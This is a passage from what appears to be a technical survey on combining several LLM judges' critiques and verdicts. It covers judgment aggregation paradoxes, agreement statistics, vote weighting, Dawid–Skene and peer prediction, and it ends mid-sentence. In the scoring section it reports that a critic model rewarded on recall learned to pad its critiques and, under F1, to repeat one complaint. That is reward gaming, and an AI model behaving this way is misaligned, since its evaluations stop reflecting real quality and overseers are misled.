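Grading a merged critique by precision and recall requires the same matching as writing one, but is more reliable than asking a model for an overall opinion. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 49 critiques were sound. It was right 73% of the time when it judged each critique directly, and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. Zeng and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared scores for code reviews with people's choices of the better of two reviews. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, scores from matched issues agreed with people's choices at 53 to 62, about as well as people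 agreed with each other, while overall ratings from 1 to 10 agreed at only 31 to 45.

The formula for the score matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start from a list of key points that a good critique should cover. A model labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of each, the score is

$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

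A critique that covers three key points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point adds twice as much to the denominator as omitting it, which is sensible. But the formula ignores complaints that aren't about any key point, so a merged critique could cover all five key points correctly, add ten invented flaws and still score 1. Since invented flaws are the main risk of keeping every critic's points, a merged critique should also be scored on ordinary precision, which counts them.

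Recall alone is even easier to exploit. When *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rewarded a model for recall, the model wrote far too many complaints. With F1 as the reward, it eventually learned to repeat the same complaint, and the researchers had to tell the grading model to look for repetition. Zeng and colleagues' scoring does not penalize repeating a correct comment, so a system that never merged duplicates would lose no marks for it. Reporting the number of comments next to the score would expose both excessive and repeated comments.

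These scores all depend on a complete reference. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write MetaCritique's reference critiques, so high recall means agreement with GPT-4. A merged critique is valuable partly because it contains problems that any one reviewer would miss, but those problems can be scored as false if the reference is incomplete. G's complaint about generators would lower a merged review's precision if the reference mentioned only empty lists. Someone should read a sample of the unmatched points before treating them as mistakes.

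### What gets lost or added in the writing

Even when the list of points is correct, the merged critique can mislead, because the model writing it may treat repetition as importance and omit an objection that only one evaluator raised, even if that objection has passed a check. It is safer to have a program finalize the list before the model writes, then check that every point appears in the final text.

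Merging also removes attribution. "The function fails on empty lists and generators" doesn't show that four reviewers raised the first problem and only G raised the second. A programmer might want to check the second more carefully or ask G for an example. Keeping a copied quote and the reviewer's name with every point, as Gusev's extraction would allow, solves this with little extra work. It also reveals additions, because a point without a quote came from the merging model. Such a point isn't necessarily wrong. MultiCritique explicitly allowed GPT-4 to repair flawed points, so its merged critiques could contain claims that none of the four critics had made. But readers who take the text for a summary of several opinions should know which points the merging model added.

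The strength of each reviewer's wording is harder to preserve. Suppose one reviewer writes that a function "may fail if a caller passes an empty list" and another writes that it "crashes". Using "crashes" in the merged critique overstates the first reviewer's confidence, while "may fail" understates the second's. Running the function on an empty list would settle this disagreement. For a claim that can't be tested this way, such as "the sample may be too small", the merged critique should keep the qualification and give the range of severities that the reviewers assigned. Even careful merging can produce inconsistent points, since each one may come from a different group of reviewers.

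## When the majority on reasons contradicts the majority on the verdict

Points that each win a majority can contradict one another, even when every judge is consistent. Suppose an answer fails if it contains a false claim and the claim matters, and otherwise passes. Three judges review an answer about two medicines, and the claim in dispute is a maximum daily dose.

| | Is the claim false? | Does the claim matter? | Verdict |
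|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Pass |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Pass |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Pass |

Every judge applied the rule correctly, but reporting the majority view on each of the three questions would violate it, because the answer would pass despite being judged to contain a false claim that matters.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts deciding cases such as contract disputes, where a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. Legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. The problem can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named this general form the discursive dilemma.

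Two majorities of the same panel always share at least one judge, so two statements that contradict each other can't both win. But three majorities may have no judge in common. In the example, each pair of winning statements has one judge who accepts both, but no judge accepts all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, majorities can be inconsistent only if the judges vote on a set of three or more statements that can't all be true together but become consistent when any one is removed.

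List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a more extreme case. Three workers will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the purchase, even though two of the three accept each condition. Similarly, if an answer earns full marks only when it is accurate, complete and clear, three evaluators could all deny it full marks, each for failing a different criterion.

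The conflict is reversed when a single flaw is enough to fail the work, as in most code review. If three reviewers each find a different serious bug, all three reject the code, but a separate vote on each bug would pass it because only one reviewer reports each bug.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more judges who decide on two independent statements and on whether both are true. It places three conditions on the aggregation rule:

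- **Universal domain.** The rule has to work for every possible combination of judgments, as long as each judge is rational.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping the judges' names never changes the result.
- **Systematicity.** The result for a statement depends only on which judges accept it, and the same support leads to the same result for every statement.

A set of judgments is rational if it is complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts). The group's result has to meet the same standard. No aggregation rule can satisfy all of these conditions.

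The example with three judges is nearly the whole proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts. "The claim is false", "the claim matters" and "the answer passes" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the reasons imply a fail, which contradicts the pass. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to fail the answer, but a fail implies both reasons, which it didn't accept.

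For a larger odd number of judges, List and Pettit add pairs in which one judge says yes to both reasons and the other says no to both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the argument still works. With an even number, the judges can split evenly on the verdict, and the rule would then have to accept both "pass" and "fail", or neither.

A higher voting threshold therefore can't meet all the conditions, and unequal voting weights don't help much either. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that the impossibility remains even if we replace anonymity with the weaker requirement that no single judge dictates every result.

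Some of the conditions are easier to give up than others. Universal domain matters less if the judges differ only in strictness. Suppose a strict judge accepts both reasons, a moderate judge accepts only that the claim is false, and a lenient judge accepts neither. The majority view on each question then matches the moderate judge's position, which is consistent. List and Pettit generalize this result to judges who can be lined up from left to right. Judges 2 and 3 in the example don't fit such a line because each is stricter than the other about something.

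A panel can also give up completeness and accept only statements with more than two thirds of the votes. Any three majorities of that size have at least one judge in common, so the accepted statements can't conflict in this example. But no statement here has that much support, so the panel would return no reasons and no verdict. Systematicity is the most questionable condition because it treats a verdict and the reasons for it as unrelated, and most practical methods drop it.

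### Four ways to a consistent result

| Method | Result for the example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the reasons and derive the verdict | False, matters, fail | The verdict of two of the three judges |
| Vote on the verdict and report the winners' reasons | Pass, with the winners split on both reasons | An agreed explanation |
| Choose the consistent position nearest to all judgments | A three-way tie | Separate decisions on each statement, and often a unique result |
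| Adopt one judge's whole judgment | Fail with judge 1, pass with judge 2 or 3 | The other judges' say, or a unique result |

Voting on the reasons, known as the premise-based procedure, always produces a verdict that the majority's reasons support. It requires an agreed set of reasons and an agreed rule for deriving the verdict from them. List and Pettit warn that people often disagree about which statements are the reasons, because someone sure of a conclusion may use it to reject a premise. The procedure also rewards dishonesty by a judge that favors a particular verdict. If judge 2 denied that the claim is false, the majority on that reason would change and the answer would pass.

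Voting on the verdict, known as the conclusion-based procedure, preserves the majority's decision but doesn't settle the reasons for it. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that this may be enough in law but not for judgment aggregation in general. Reporting only the winning side's reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. Judge 2 passed the answer because it thought the false claim didn't matter, and judge 3 because it thought the claim was true. The report has to give both explanations, since either one alone would misrepresent one of the judges. With three conditions, the majority views on the conditions among the winning judges can even contradict their own verdict, as in the pay example, where all three workers are on the winning side.

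When an answer fails only if two reasons both hold, everyone in a majority that fails it accepts both reasons, so a vote on each reason fails it too. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) makes this point for a jury. Voting on reasons is therefore at least as strict as voting on the verdict when a fail requires several conditions, and at least as lenient when one flaw is enough.

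*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the procedures by assigning each judge a probability of being right about each reason. With three independent judges who are each right about a given reason 70% of the time, this model gives these chances of a correct verdict.

| True situation | Vote on reasons | Vote on verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false and matters | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of the two is true | 83.1% | 88.6% |
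| Neither is true | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on reasons catches more bad answers than voting on the verdict, but it also wrongly fails more good ones. It suits the medical example, where missing a dangerous dose is worse than a false alarm. However, real judges may share errors.

Choosing the nearest consistent position requires a measure of distance, usually the number of statements on which two positions differ. By this measure, each of the three judges' positions has a total distance of 4 from the panel, and rejecting both reasons has a total of 5. The majority position has a total of only 3, but the rule excludes it because it is contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* works through the same pattern for a court and finds the same three-way tie.

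It also reports an objection by Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins that this measure counts some disagreements twice. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about whether the claim matters, and their different verdicts follow from that. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one position into the other, which makes the distance between these judges 1 instead of 2. The totals become 2 for judge 1's position and 3 for each of the others. This breaks the tie and the answer fails, so the choice of distance measure can decide the verdict.

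Adopting one judge's whole judgment guarantees a consistent result because each judge is consistent. A panel can name the judge in advance, which gives up anonymity, or use the "average-voter rule", which is MBR selection applied to coded judgments. This rule treats the judges equally but produces the same tie here, so it needs a tie-breaker or the other distance measure. Its advantage for written judgments is that it returns the reasons and the verdict in one text.

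### Shared findings and different priorities

All of these methods assume that the judges use the same rule to get from reasons to a verdict. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 language models which response was better overall in each of 50,013 pairs. In separate requests, the models compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The models gave fixed choices, not written critiques.

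The main test used 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the definite verdicts went to the less popular response. Two judges agreed on which response was better 49.8% of the time, but agreed on the attributes 84.3% of the time. The high agreement on attributes is the more informative result, because the 49.8% mostly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. A split that close among 21 judges always gives agreement of about 50%. Seven human raters showed a similar gap on 21 hand-picked cases, with 57.6% agreement on the overall verdict and 92.8% on attributes.

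In one case, 19 judges compared two answers about a home workout. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 who gave a stable answer on insight found A more insightful. Yet eight preferred A overall and 11 preferred B.

Different priorities can explain such a split. Cao and colleagues model a judge's choice as

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

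where $d_k$ is 1 if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if the comparison is unclear. The weight $w_k$ describes how much the attribute affects the judge's choices, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose $b$ is 0 and a judge gives insight a weight of 2 and specificity a weight of 1. For the workout answers, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the judge prefers A with a probability of 73%. Swapping the weights makes the sum −1 and the probability 27%, although the findings are the same.

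The fitted weights differ between judges. Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gives more to empathy than to correctness. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted to different halves of the data, so the differences between judges aren't just noise.

Different priorities probably don't explain all the disagreement about winners. When two judges had at least 20 stable attribute findings in common and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. With at least 40 in common, the figure fell to 7.5%, perhaps because the pairs being judged were clearer or because fewer relevant differences went unmeasured.

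Cao and colleagues also caution that agreement on some important attributes is much lower than the average. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Judges with opposite verdicts therefore often disagree about the facts as well as priorities.

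The high average also depends on which comparisons count. An attribute was included only if both judges gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. On the selected pairs, 18.7% of the possible comparisons met this condition. In a check on the wider collection with 19 judges and no swapping, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% overall, so the gap disappeared. When "no clear difference" counted as an answer, agreement beyond chance was higher on the overall choice than on attributes. The result therefore holds only for differences that judges can identify reliably.

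When judges share findings but weigh them differently, a vote on the findings can't settle the verdict until someone sets the weights. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's findings and fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs. The gain was 4.0 points excluding one dataset whose labels were easy to predict from style. The right weights also depend on whose preferences the labels record. Picking the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another.

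## Panels of judge models and how their verdicts are weighted

Most systems with several judges sidestep conflicts between reasons and verdicts by combining only the verdicts. Such a panel usually works in five steps:

1. Choose several judge models, preferably from different companies.
2. Hide information that could bias them, such as the name of the model that wrote the work and the other judges' verdicts. If they compare two answers, show each pair in both orders.
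3. Collect a judgment from each model.
4. Have a program code the verdict in each judgment.
5. Combine the verdicts with an aggregation rule.

The order of the answers affects weak judges most. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on two-option questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time, a small Qwen model 21%, and GPT-4o 50%.

Coding free-form judgments as labels discards the reasons, as in the four-to-one vote on the five reviews of `average`, and gives "may fail" and "crashes" the same label. The program can also fail to find a verdict, for example when the judge refuses or ignores the requested format. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found such failures in 0.6% of judgments on one dataset and 3.4% on another, with a rate of 33% for the smallest judge. Some programs then record a zero, which looks like a very harsh score.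 Recording the verdict as missing would be safer.

Apart from the work on peer prediction, all the evidence in this section concerns coded verdicts, not written critiques.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often test a panel by measuring how far its judges agree with people or with each other. Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges that pass nearly everything will agree on most answers even if their verdicts have nothing to do with quality. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

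$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its verdicts at random but at its usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers, and each passes four that the other fails.

| | Both pass | They disagree | Both fail | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
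|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good answers | 90 | 8 | 2 | 92% | 88.7% | 0.29 |
| Half good, half bad | 46 | 8 | 46 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

In the first row, each judge passes 94 answers, so chance alone would give agreement on $0.94^2 + 0.06^2$, or 88.7%, of them.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges and allows for missing verdicts:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

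$D_o$ is the average share of judge pairs that disagree about an item, and $D_e$ is the share that would disagree if all the verdicts were shuffled among the items. Alpha is also 0.29 for the first row of the table.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the correction can matter. Six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o mini's responses. The English requests included 300 about advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or automated decisions about people, and 56 about violence, crime and other overt harms.

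| Question to the judges | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |

The judges agreed on helpfulness 90% of the time for both kinds of request, but this was much better than chance only for overt harm. Nearly all the advice got the same label, so the judges would have agreed on most of it by chance.

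Alpha can be low even when the judges are good. GPT-4o mini almost never refused to give advice, and judging from the figures, only a handful of about 1,800 verdicts were "refused". With so few, one or two disputed cases can change alpha a lot. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers.

The negative alpha for safety may have a different cause, because Haiku labelled most of the advice unsafe and the other judges did not. If one judge out of six called every response unsafe and the other five called every response safe, raw agreement would be 67% and alpha would be −0.20. A constant difference in standards can therefore produce an alpha near or below zero, as erratic verdicts can.

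### Three small judges against GPT-4

The idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) tested a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. All three models and the GPT-4 judge used for comparison are now long out of date.

For factual questions, each judge read a model's answer and a reference answer and decided whether the model was correct, and the majority verdict was final. Human annotators decided whether the model's answer contained the reference answer, and the table gives each judge's kappa with the annotators.

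| Judge | Google searches | Trivia | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions, but it only narrowly beat its own best member on two and lost to it on the other. GPT-4's low score on the Google search questions was partly due to the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected it was using too much outside knowledge for what was basically a matching task, and an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

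The judges scored responses to harder, open-ended requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Each judge gave a score from 1 to 5, and the panel took the mean. The panel's ranking of models correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4 placed another version of itself second, while people placed it fourth. A mixed panel reduces the effect of such favouritism because only one member shares a family with any given model.

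The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo at the prices of the time. The experiments are good evidence that several cheap judges could match an expensive one on these tasks, but weaker evidence that voting itself helps, since Haiku alone did nearly as well as the panel on the factual questions.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

The obvious starting point is to weight all judges equally, taking the mean of their scores or the majority vote on their labels. A stricter system can require every judge to agree, as *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does before accepting generated database queries.

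If some judges are more accurate than others, they should have more influence. For a choice between two verdicts, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability $p$ is

$$w = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones, whose weights total 2.03. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the rule reverses its vote and gives it as much influence as a judge that is right 70% of the time. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate on average if the judges' errors are independent, and that equal votes are best when all the judges are equally accurate. Real judges, however, tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges carried only about two votes' worth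 of information.

The formula also requires each judge's accuracy. If people have labelled a few hundred items, this can be estimated by counting how often each judge is right. Without labels, the accuracies have to be estimated from the pattern of agreement among the judges.

### Dawid–Skene

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979, long before language models. It estimates the correct labels and the judges' error rates together:

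1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional label.
2. For each judge $k$, estimate $\theta_k(y \mid c)$, the probability that it returns verdict $y$ when the correct label is $c$.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

If $\pi_c$ is the share of items whose correct label is $c$, the probability in the third step is

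$$P(c \mid y_1, \dots, y_K) \propto \pi_c \prod_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k(y_k \mid c)$$

The method can handle strict and lenient judges because it uses a separate error rate for each label. Suppose a lenient judge passes 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. A "pass" from this judge multiplies the odds that the answer is good by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A "fail" multiplies the odds that the answer is bad by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

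*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on pairs of responses where one response was known to be better. With 38 judges on JudgeBench, Dawid–Skene was right 70.9% of the time and majority voting 70.4%. With 104 judges on RewardBench, the figures were 92.7% and 90.2%.

Dawid–Skene's probabilities were far too confident on JudgeBench. The average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct answer, was 1.68, while always answering "50%" would give 0.69. Multiplying the evidence from 38 judges as if they were independent can turn a modest majority into near certainty. Some newer methods, such as CARE, also model the correlation between judges. Dawid–Skene also can't correct a mistake that most judges share, because it would label the majority's verdict correct and lower the weight of any judge that dissented.

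### Learning reliability from pairwise preferences

When judges compare texts in pairs, the Bradley–Terry model can turn the comparisons into a ranking. It gives each text $i$ a quality $s_i$ and assumes that a larger gap in quality makes a preference more likely. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, add a parameter $\sigma_k$ for each judge $k$:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

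BT-sigma fits a quality score for each text and a parameter $\sigma_k$ for each judge to the preference probabilities that the judges reported, without using human labels. If one text's quality score is higher than another's by 1, a judge with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ should prefer it with a probability of 88%, and a judge with $\sigma_k = 2$ with a probability of only 62%. Judges whose preferences fit a single ranking get a small $\sigma_k$ and more influence than judges whose preferences often go in circles, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

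Eight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries of news articles on four criteria. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.51 with BT-sigma, 0.49 with the Bradley–Terry model alone and 0.45 with simple averages of the judges' probabilities. Gemma 2 9B alone reached 0.50 with the plain Bradley–Terry model, so using all eight judges with BT-sigma added only 0.01. BT-sigma's weighting is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, and its learned reliabilities had a correlation of 0.72 with the judges' actual performance. But the reliabilities depend on consistency, so a judge that always prefers the longer summary could get a high weight.

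### Inverse surprising popularity

Another group of rules uses what each judge's answer implies about the others' answers. In 2017, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed that a group should choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, if you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many will wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, so they predict a lot of yes votes. As a result, "no" gets more votes than predicted, and the group chooses it.

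Ai and colleagues don't ask models for predictions. They estimate them from past answers, by counting how often judge $i$ gives an answer $s$ on questions where judge $j$ gives a particular answer. They also found that the original rule does worse than majority voting in their setting, so they inverted it. With two possible answers and $N$ judges, each answer's score is

$$\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = s) \;-\; \sum_i \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(A_i = s \mid A_j = \text{the answer } j \text{ did not give})$$

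The first sum counts the votes for $s$. The rest is the expected number of votes for $s$ if the judges had given the opposite answers.

Suppose two judges are always right, two guess at random, and both guessers are wrong on one question, so a majority vote ties. The two good judges always agreed on past questions, so if one had given the wrong answer, the other would have too. This lowers the expected vote for the right answer to 5/3, while the expected vote for the wrong answer is 7/3. Each answer actually received 2 votes. The right answer wins because it received more votes than expected. The original rule would have chosen the wrong answer.

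Four models chose the better of two responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. Inverse surprising popularity was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote and 73.1% for the best single model. Using its answers as provisional labels to estimate each model's accuracy, then applying the logarithmic weights, raised this to 73.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the best single model beat every combination.

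In the example, the rule works because two judges that always agree are probably both good. But they could be near-copies that make the same mistakes, and past answers alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. When Ai and colleagues used eight models, two from each of four families, the rule still beat majority voting by 1.0 percentage point on UltraFeedback. The rule also needs a fixed set of possible answers, and they leave open-ended answers to future work.

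### Choosing different judges for each item

A single weight per judge assumes that the judge is equally reliable on everything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, drop this assumption in a method called Jury-on-Demand. For every judge and criterion, they train a small classifier on human-scored examples to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human score. The classifier uses features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions. If three selected judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 2, 3 and 3, the result is 2.55.

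Jury-on-Demand, which weights judges differently for each item, was tested with a pool of ten judges. In one task, the judges rated how well retrieved documents supported an answer. The rank correlation with human scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.68 for Jury-on-Demand, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the average of all ten. Fixed weights from a linear regression reached 0.65, so most of the improvement over the simple average came from learning weights, and less came from changing them for each item.

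The system's choices seemed sensible. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as two other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, where it gave too many top scores. The system rarely selected it for long answers. The drawback is that the system needs human scores. Li and colleagues found that the learned patterns only partly carried over to subjects outside the training data.

### Limiting the pull of a failed judge

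All of these weights depend on a judge's record, which doesn't help when a normally good judge fails on one item. With a mean, a single absurd score can ruin the result, and a bigger panel is no protection if the score is absurd enough. RoPoLL, the method that Acharya and colleagues propose, replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores:

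$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

Each $y_i$ is a list of scores on several criteria. Suppose two judges score an answer (4, 3) and (3, 4) for accuracy and clarity, and the program records (0, 0) for a third because it couldn't read the reply. The mean is (2.33, 2.33), and the geometric median is (3.21, 3.21). If the program had recorded (−100, −100) instead, the mean would fall to (−31, −31), but the geometric median would not change. A program can find the geometric median by starting from the mean, weighting each judge by one divided by the distance between that judge's scores and the current point, taking the weighted mean as the new point, and repeating.

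In one test, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total scored responses from HelpSteer 2, a set with human ratings on five criteria. The researchers replaced 30% of the judges' score lists with random combinations of the highest and lowest possible scores. Combining the scores with the geometric median gave a root-mean-square error of 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. On uncorrupted data, the geometric median's error was slightly higher than the mean's, by a median of 0.9% and a maximum of 6.4%.

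The corruption rate was artificial, and far above the 0.6% that occurred naturally on that dataset. A program that recognises an unreadable reply can also leave it out. The geometric median is more useful against failures that look like valid scores, such as a judge that gives everything full marks. It can't help if two judges out of three fail in the same way.

### Scoring a judgment by what it predicts

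The weighting rules so far need labels or scores, but peer prediction can work with the text itself. The original version, which Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report on the same thing. This requires knowing how reports are related, which is hard to estimate for text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the relationship with a language model, which can assign a probability to any text given another.

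Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turn this into a score for evaluators. If $x$ is the review being scored and $y$ is another review of the same work, the score is

$$\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y)$$

Suppose a model assigns review B a log-probability of −40 on its own, −28 given review A and −39 given review D. A's score is 12 and D's is 1, because A's report that the function crashes on an empty list makes B's complaint much easier to predict.

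Reviews can also predict each other for uninteresting reasons, such as a shared style or topic. Both methods therefore have a model rewrite and summarise the reviews first, to make the style uniform. They can also include a synopsis $z$ of the work, such as a paper's abstract, in both terms:

$$\ln P(y \mid x, z) - \ln P(y \mid z)$$

A review that only repeats the abstract then earns almost nothing.

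Lu and colleagues tested their version on reviews from ICLR. The average score fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further with one by GPT-3.5. Including the abstract made both drops larger. The review to be predicted was written by a person, so some of the gap may reflect habits that human reviewers share. Xu and colleagues compared their score with GPT-4o's direct ratings of reviews. The two correlated similarly with human ratings, but GPT-4o's ratings rose when the researchers padded every review with the same meaningless sentences or had a model rephrase it. The peer-prediction scores didn't rise significantly in either case.

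This is some of the best evidence on free-form judgments, because it requires neither a coded verdict nor a correct answer. An evaluator's average score over many pieces of work could also serve as its weight in a panel. But the method rewards whatever evaluators have in common. If E and F both wrongly complain that the division truncates, each review helps to predict the other and both score well, while G's correct complaint about generators doesn't help to predict what anyone else wrote. Xu and colleagues prove that a more informative evaluator scores at least as high on average, apart from errors in the language model's predictions. However, the proof assumes that the two reviews are independent given the work, so it doesn't cover shared mistakes of this kind.

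### Keeping only the best judges

If accuracies are known, a simpler option is to drop the weak judges, which improved accuracy in Li's experiments. On JudgeBench, a panel of all 38 judges, weighted by accuracy, was right 73.9% of the time, while a panel of the three best was right 80.3%. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 93.6% with all 104 judges to 95.9% with the best five. The experiments used half of the labelled pairs to choose and weight the judges and the other half to test them.

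*Calibrate, Don't Curate* argues for keeping all the judges when the goal is a reliable probability instead of a single verdict. In theory, an extra judge can't make the best possible prediction worse, because a predictor that knows how the judge behaves can always ignore it. A weak judge may also help by disagreeing on difficult items. To test this, Li combined the votes into a probability for each pair, then calibrated it by fitting a curve that maps the panel's probabilities to the observed frequencies. On RewardBench 2, the average surprise was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five. The full panel also beat the best three and the best five on the other three datasets. In the main comparisons, a smaller panel did better only on LLMBar, where the best ten judges very slightly beat all 53.

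These values are suspiciously low. If the panel gives the correct response a probability below 50%, the surprise is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The calibrated average on JudgeBench was 0.016, so the panel can have been wrong in this way on at most 2.3% of pairs, yet before calibration it was wrong on 26%. A curve that only rescales the panel's probability can't normally remove so many errors. It could if the correct response nearly always had the same label in the data, because the fitted curve would then favour that label regardless of the judges' verdicts. Until someone rules this out, the case for keeping weak judges rests mainly on the theory, which assumes that their error rates are known exactly.

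The choice also requires labelled examples, and Li excludes open-ended evaluation without known answers. For written critiques, verdict accuracy may be the wrong basis for dropping a judge, because a judge with a poor record on "pass" or "fail" might still be the only one whose critique mentions what happens when a caller passes a generator.

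## How many independent opinions a panel contains

Adding a judge to a panel helps only if its verdict contains something that the other verdicts don't. The classic argument for large panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It has three premises:

1. One of two possible verdicts is correct.
2. Each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. The judges' mistakes are independent, so for anyone who knows the correct verdict, one judge's vote is no help in predicting another's.

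If all three conditions hold, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a panel of three, 90% in a panel of nine and 98% in a panel of 25.

It is safe to assume one correct verdict for "Does `average([])` raise an error?" but not for "Is this function correct?", which depends on what the caller expects. Judges usually do better than chance overall, but they can do worse on particular questions. If most judges have learned from old Python code that division truncates, each might be right about division only 40% of the time. A majority of nine would then be right 27% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

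Independence fails much more consistently. Kohli had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, while AlphaNLI asks for the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. On MNLI, each model was right 64% to 72% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine models would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but this happened on 51.

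### The effective number of judges

Suppose each of $k$ judges gets a 1 for an error and a 0 otherwise, all with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $r$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

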